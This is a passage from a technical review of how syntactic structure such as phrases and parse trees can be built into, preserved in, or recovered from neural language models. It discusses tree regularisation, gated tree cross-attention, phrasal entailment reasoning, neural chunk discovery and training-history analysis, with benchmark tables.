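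The BERT-era results make it fairly likely that the lower layers of Wu and colleagues' encoder still contained chunk information after the gate stopped marking it. This is less certain for the encoder's output, which the gate takes as input, because the output comes from the top of the encoder, where RoBERTa and XLNet lost the most. But summarisation depends on the output vectors of many words, so those vectors are less likely to deteriorate from lack of use than the ones a sentence classifier doesn't use.

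## Keeping structure by design or recovering it afterwards

Further training can remove a structure from the part of the model where researchers read it. To keep a model interpretable, they can build phrases in and preserve them during training, as Wu and colleagues did when they kept rewarding the parser's labels during summarisation. Alternatively, they can let training run and then look for recurring units in the trained model. In published results, building structure in makes a model much worse at its task only when the structure restricts what reaches the output.

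### A loss that sets phrases apart

In *Sneaking Syntax into Transformer Language Models with Tree Regularization*, Nandi, Manning and Murty (2025) added a loss that makes some of a model's hidden states reflect a parse tree. This loss, tree regularisation, acts on whole phrases, whereas the penalty Chen and colleagues used to suppress syntactic attention acts on links between words.

In a model that reads from left to right, the hidden state h(j) at word j summarises the text so far. Nandi and colleagues take this state from a few attention heads in one layer and scale it to length 1. They want each phrase to be independent of its surroundings, which they define as being at right angles to them. The independence score for the words from i to j is

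SCIN(i, j) = |sin(angle between h(j) and h(i−1))| + |sin(angle between h(j+1) and h(j))|

The first term compares the end of the phrase with the state just before it, and the second compares it with the state one word later. Each term ranges from 0 to 1.

The parser's tree then determines which scores should be high. "Deeply fried fish" can split into "deeply fried" and "fish", which is correct, or into "deeply" and "fried fish". The score s of a split is the sum of the scores of its two parts, and the loss for the phrase is

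loss = log(sum of exp(s) over all possible splits) − s(correct split)

If the correct split scores 2.6 and the other scores 2.0, the loss is 0.44, and training lowers it by widening the difference. Nandi and colleagues add up this loss over all the phrases in the tree.

They trained a 16-layer model, applying the loss to two of the eight heads in layer 12 at every tenth step, which made training about 25% slower. The finished model has the same architecture as an ordinary one and doesn't need a parser. In the table, SyntaxGym is a set of grammar tests based on surprisal at particular words. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average surprisal in bits, so lower is better.

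| Training | BLiMP | SyntaxGym | Perplexity, same corpus | Perplexity, Penn Treebank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.2 | 71.9 | 21.6 | 49.1 |
| With the parser's trees | 74.8 | 80.0 | 22.3 | 44.6 |
| With random trees | 73.4 | 71.8 | – | – |

The model predicts text from the training corpus slightly worse, by about 0.05 bits per token, but it predicts the Treebank better. Random trees produced nearly half of the gain on BLiMP, so that part doesn't depend on correct grammar. The gain on SyntaxGym is more convincing because random trees didn't produce it.

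*A Systematic Study of Compositional Syntactic Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports a similar comparison for models that generate a tree along with the words. Trees that always branch left or always branch right gave worse perplexity and much worse grammar scores than real parses. Random trees did not hurt the latent-tree networks, but their task was judging entailment, which seems to depend less on grammar than predicting words does.

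Tree regularisation also changed which rule small transformers learned for forming questions. After 500,000 steps, average accuracy on sentences that distinguish the hierarchical rule from the alternative was 99.6% with the regularisation and 42.1% without it. Accuracy settled after about 43,000 steps instead of 460,000, so the hierarchical rule need not arrive late.

The tree loss can make a model worse at predicting text when the parsed sentences differ from the text the model learns to predict. Nandi and colleagues trained a model to predict only Wikipedia text and applied the tree loss to news sentences. Grammar scores still rose, but perplexity on the Treebank became 24% worse.

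Cutting the sentence at its highest-scoring split and repeating this within each part recovers the tree without a trained probe. In layer 12, the trees had an F1 of 95.2 over nested phrases, measured against automatic parses of new text. The trees were close to random in layer 1, improved up to layer 12 and were close to random again by layer 16.

Nandi and colleagues conclude that the later layers use the syntactic representation to compute something non-syntactic. But they looked for the same geometry in the corresponding heads of every layer, so the later layers may still represent the tree in another form. It is also unclear whether the trees would remain in layer 12 if training continued without the loss, and the chunk gate's collapse is a reason to doubt that they would.

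### Attaching a parser to a trained model

Gao, Wang and Ding (2026), in *Gated Tree Cross-Attention for Checkpoint-Compatible Syntax Injection in Decoder-Only LLMs*, give a pretrained model a parse tree to consult. A parser analyses the input in advance, and a small encoder turns each phrase into a vector. Tokens attend to these vectors at every layer, with small phrases available in the lower layers and larger ones higher up. In simplified form, the update is

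new state = old state + 0.15 × mask × (gated information from the tree)

Each attention head has a learned gate between 0 and 1, which controls how much of the information it passes on. The mask is 0 for the answer options in a multiple-choice question, so the tree doesn't alter their hidden states directly.

Adding a new component to a trained model can disrupt what the model already does, so Gao and colleagues train in three stages and keep the original weights frozen throughout.

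1. They train small adapter matrices on multiple-choice questions, with the tree component switched off.
2. They freeze the adapters and train only the tree component. Its coefficient rises from 0 to 0.15 over the first tenth of this stage.
3. They train the adapters and the tree component together.

The table gives results for Qwen-2.5-7B. CoLA tests whether a model can judge sentences as acceptable, and MMLU tests general knowledge.

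| Version | BLiMP | CoLA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 78.58 | 59.71 | 69.98 |
| Adapters only | 80.87 | 53.31 | 70.12 |
| Adapters and tree component, trained in one stage | 80.27 | 52.75 | 69.55 |
| After stage 2 | 83.50 | 54.13 | 68.07 |
| After stage 3 | 83.12 | 56.59 | 71.02 |
| Full method with a weaker parser | 78.25 | 54.21 | 67.33 |
| Full method with random trees | 74.36 | 50.36 | 64.58 |

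The model's MMLU score fell by about two points when it learned to use the tree. The joint stage recovered this loss while keeping most of the gain on BLiMP. Training everything at once gave no gain over training adapters alone. The final model generally improved on the original, but still scored three points lower on CoLA. In Llama-3-8B, CoLA rose from 53.57 to 56.69 and BLiMP from 79.95 to 84.61.

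The model depends heavily on good parses. With the weaker parser, it did slightly worse on BLiMP than the original model, which used no trees. The gates could in principle have blocked bad trees, but evidently they didn't block them well enough.

Gao and colleagues prevent each token from reading phrases that end later in the text, so that the model can't look ahead. Some information about later words can still reach the model, because the parser has analysed the whole sentence. In "the old man sat", a completed phrase "the old man" is available at "man". In "the old man the boats", a correct parse has no such phrase. This difference gives the model information about the next word, which could account for part of the BLiMP gain.

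In this design, the tree can't vanish during training because the parser supplies it, but the model may stop using it. Gao and colleagues suggest reading the gates to see whether this has happened. A gate near 0 means that a head doesn't use the tree. A gate near 1 is harder to interpret, because the information it lets through may have little effect on the output. The gates also don't show what grammar the original model learned on its own.

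### Making the answer depend on phrases

Mou, a co-author of the chunk-gate work, also worked on *Weakly Supervised Explainable Phrasal Reasoning with Neural Fuzzy Logic* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). Its model judges whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The model has a readable intermediate step and is trained end to end from the final answer. Hand-written rules extract its phrases, whereas the chunk gate learns them. The model then pairs phrases from the two sentences that are each other's closest match.

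A small network then gives each pair a probability of entailment, contradiction and neutrality. Fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, combines these into scores for the whole sentence:

- The entailment score is the geometric mean of the pairs' entailment probabilities.
- The contradiction score is the highest contradiction probability of any matched pair.
- The neutral score is the highest neutral probability of any pair, multiplied by 1 minus the contradiction score.

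Suppose the first sentence describes several men pulling in a fishing net and the second describes one man holding the net. The pair "several men" and "one man" might score 0.05 for entailment, 0.90 for contradiction and 0.05 for neutrality, while the pair of verb phrases might score 0.80, 0.05 and 0.15. The entailment score for the whole sentence pair is then √(0.05 × 0.80) = 0.20, the contradiction score is 0.90, and the neutral score is 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.015. Dividing by their sum gives contradiction a probability of 81%, and one can see that the pair "several men" and "one man" is responsible.

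All these steps have gradients almost everywhere, so the network can learn its phrase labels from sentence labels alone. The researchers evaluated the phrase labels by comparing them with human annotations. The reasoning score in the table is an average of F1 scores.

| Model | Sentence accuracy | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT, no phrase reasoning | 91.4 | – |
| Phrase reasoner, phrases with sentence context | 87.56 | 56.32 |
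| Phrase reasoner, phrases alone | 79.36 | 59.93 |
| Agreement between people | – | 71.02 |

Wu, Zhang and colleagues report that phrase reasoning lowers accuracy by 2 to 4 points in the version where each phrase's vector also includes context from the whole sentence. The version with the best explanations scores about 12 points below Sentence-BERT.

Context helps accuracy partly by letting the model bypass the reasoning. If every phrase vector contains information about the whole sentence, the network can predict the sentence's label and assign it to each pair. In a version without fine-tuning of the underlying language model, the researchers replaced the logical rules with a simple average, which raised accuracy by 0.43 points but lowered the reasoning score by 6. When they instead divided the sentences into random phrases, accuracy fell by only 1.4 points and the reasoning score by 11.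 A model with an explicit step for phrases can therefore answer well even if its phrase labels are poor explanations.

### How much readable structure costs

Tree regularisation constrains a quarter of the heads in one layer, which leaves the model many other routes from input to output. Gated tree cross-attention adds a component without removing any. Both methods improved some scores and did little harm. The phrase reasoner derives every answer from a few phrase labels, and its accuracy fell most when those labels had to be based on the phrases alone. This fits the earlier explanation for the chunk gate, whose decoder received the input only through chunks.

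Comparisons with other designs are less clear, but they show that strongly syntactic models don't always predict text worse. Sartran, Barrett and colleagues (2022) introduced Transformer Grammars, which use a special attention mask to compress each completed phrase into one representation. They report better sentence-level perplexity than several strong baselines. In Nandi and colleagues' comparison, however, Transformer Grammars have a perplexity of 30.3, against 21.6 for the ordinary model. The first figure comes from earlier work, so differences in the models and baselines may explain the conflict. Pushdown Layers, another syntactic design in that comparison, scored 82.3 on SyntaxGym with a perplexity of 19.9. It did better than the ordinary model on both measures, though it is slower to run.

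Tree regularisation can limit the damage from fine-tuning. Nandi and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 1.3 billion parameters on MultiNLI, with and without a tree regularisation loss. Accuracy on MultiNLI was about two points higher with the loss. On MoNLI, a test designed to expose shortcuts, the model's accuracy was 50.3% before fine-tuning. It fell to 1.9% without the loss, but only to 43.5% with it.

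So readable structure does not always reduce a model's performance. When the model can ignore the structure, performance tends to drop little, but the structure also explains less of what the model does.

### Looking for units in the activity itself

In *Discovering Chunks in Neural Embeddings for Interpretability*, Wu, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) leave the network as it is and look for recurring patterns in its activity. They borrow the word "chunk" from psychology, where it means a recurring pattern that people perceive as a unit. Their later *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking* (2025) defines a neural chunk as all the activity patterns in some subset of neurons that are close enough to an average pattern.

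One method for small recurrent networks sorts each neuron's activity into a few levels, so every hidden state becomes a string of digits. It then repeatedly merges strings that often follow one another, much as compression software merges common sequences of characters. In a network trained on letter sequences containing "ABCD", a look-up table recovered the input letters from these strings perfectly on test data.

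Large models have too many neurons for this, so the researchers start from a known word such as "cheese". They average the hidden states at every occurrence of the word in the training text and keep the neurons whose activations always stay within a set tolerance of their average. The radius of the chunk is the largest deviation seen in training. If a new state falls within that radius, the method predicts that the word is present. They choose the tolerance that best separates occurrences of the word from other text.

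A neuron with nearly constant activity on all text would also pass the tolerance test, so the selected neurons may include many that aren't specific to the word "cheese". Such neurons don't stop the method from detecting words, but they matter for the causal tests.

In those tests, the researchers either set the selected neurons of Llama-3-8B to their "cheese" pattern or set them to zero. Setting the pattern steered the generated text towards cheese, while zeroing the neurons could make the model avoid the word even when the prompt invited it. These results suggest that the patterns influence the output. Zeroing an equal number of other neurons would show whether the avoidance is specific to these neurons or comes from general damage.

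The evidence in small networks is more precise. When the researchers replaced a hidden state with the one that normally follows another letter, the network's next prediction changed as expected. They also helped a network learn the new sequence "ABCDLMN" by inserting, after "D", a state that already led it to predict "L", so part of the accuracy gain follows directly from the intervention.

When no labels are available, the researchers learn a dictionary of 2,000 directions for each layer, so that every hidden state points in nearly the same direction as one of them. They trained it on Llama's activity as it processed *Emma*. Some entries correlated strongly with parts of speech, but the researchers measured this on 5,000 words, an average of 2.5 per entry, and reported the best match for each part of speech. With so many entries, some strong matches could occur by chance or because an entry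 detects one common word.

These neural chunks need not be phrases. One corresponds to the word "cheese", others correspond to commas, and another corresponds to a narrative pattern in which someone goes to a place that sells food, buys something, eats it and reacts. The dictionary assigns each token's state to an entry separately, and Wu, Alaniz and colleagues leave units of several tokens to future work. A network could have thousands of neural chunks without representing where any noun phrase begins.

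One could still use the method to look for phrases by averaging the states at the first words of labelled chunks and computing phrase F1 for the resulting detector. This would be a stricter test than a linear probe, which can succeed if chunk starts differ from other words along just one direction, because averaging requires a set of neurons whose activity is similar at all chunk starts.

### Repeating the test after an update

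Researchers who recover units afterwards avoid the drawbacks of building them in, but their results describe only the checkpoint they examined. Wu, Alaniz and colleagues found more neural chunks in trained networks than in untrained ones, but did not follow individual chunks through later checkpoints. If further training rotated the hidden states, the region previously identified for "cheese" would no longer match the word's location, even though the model still represented the word.

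Researchers therefore need to retest an explanation whenever the weights change. As with frozen and retrained probes, they should run the old detector alongside a newly fitted one, then repeat the intervention. If the new detector works but the old intervention has no effect, the function may have moved elsewhere in the model, as happened in Pythia-1B when another head took over agreement.

Names can hide such changes. People may keep calling a component a chunk gate after it has begun to mark a boundary at every word, or call an output a phrase label when it mostly repeats the sentence's label. A monitoring tool that relied on either name would keep producing plausible but misleading readings. The safest practice is to store each name with the test that justified it and to withdraw the name if the test later fails.

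### The case for studying training history

Saphra and Lopez made one of the first comparisons of a language model with taggers throughout training. Saphra argues that a finished model is not enough to explain how its structure arose. The final checkpoint can't show whether a structure was a step towards something else. For example, no one could tell from the summarising network's final checkpoint that its gate had ever marked phrases.

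In *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, Kendiukhov (2025) compares studying finished models to anatomy and studying their training to embryology. In his view, watching training could let developers notice the precursors of unsafe behaviour and intervene before it forms, whereas analysing the finished model can only diagnose existing problems. He suggests that how capabilities form may be a more fundamental question than what they are.

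One can reply that only the present mechanism matters, because people use the finished model. An auditor who wants to know whether a model relies on phrases has to intervene on that model, not on an earlier checkpoint. A head's importance at step 2,000 is no evidence that the model still uses it at step 143,000. Researchers who look at training history can even be misled into crediting a component with a function it has lost. For many models, the earlier checkpoints also aren't public.

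This reply is right about what a fixed model does now, but weaker on why the model has a certain component or whether training could have produced a different one. For example, the suppressed models in Chen and colleagues' work that learned another strategy early never formed the usual syntactic attention. Inspecting their final weights could show that this attention was missing, but not that an earlier penalty had prevented it.

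Developers also fine-tune and update many models. Past checkpoints can then help predict which explanations will survive the next update, although researchers have not yet tested such predictions for phrase structure. Kendiukhov's hope of early intervention has some support, since the tree loss and the continued reward for chunks both show that developers can influence structure while it forms. Both methods worked because the researchers already knew which structure they wanted and had a parser to supply it. Unsafe behaviour has no equivalent of a parser, so detecting its precursors would be much harder.
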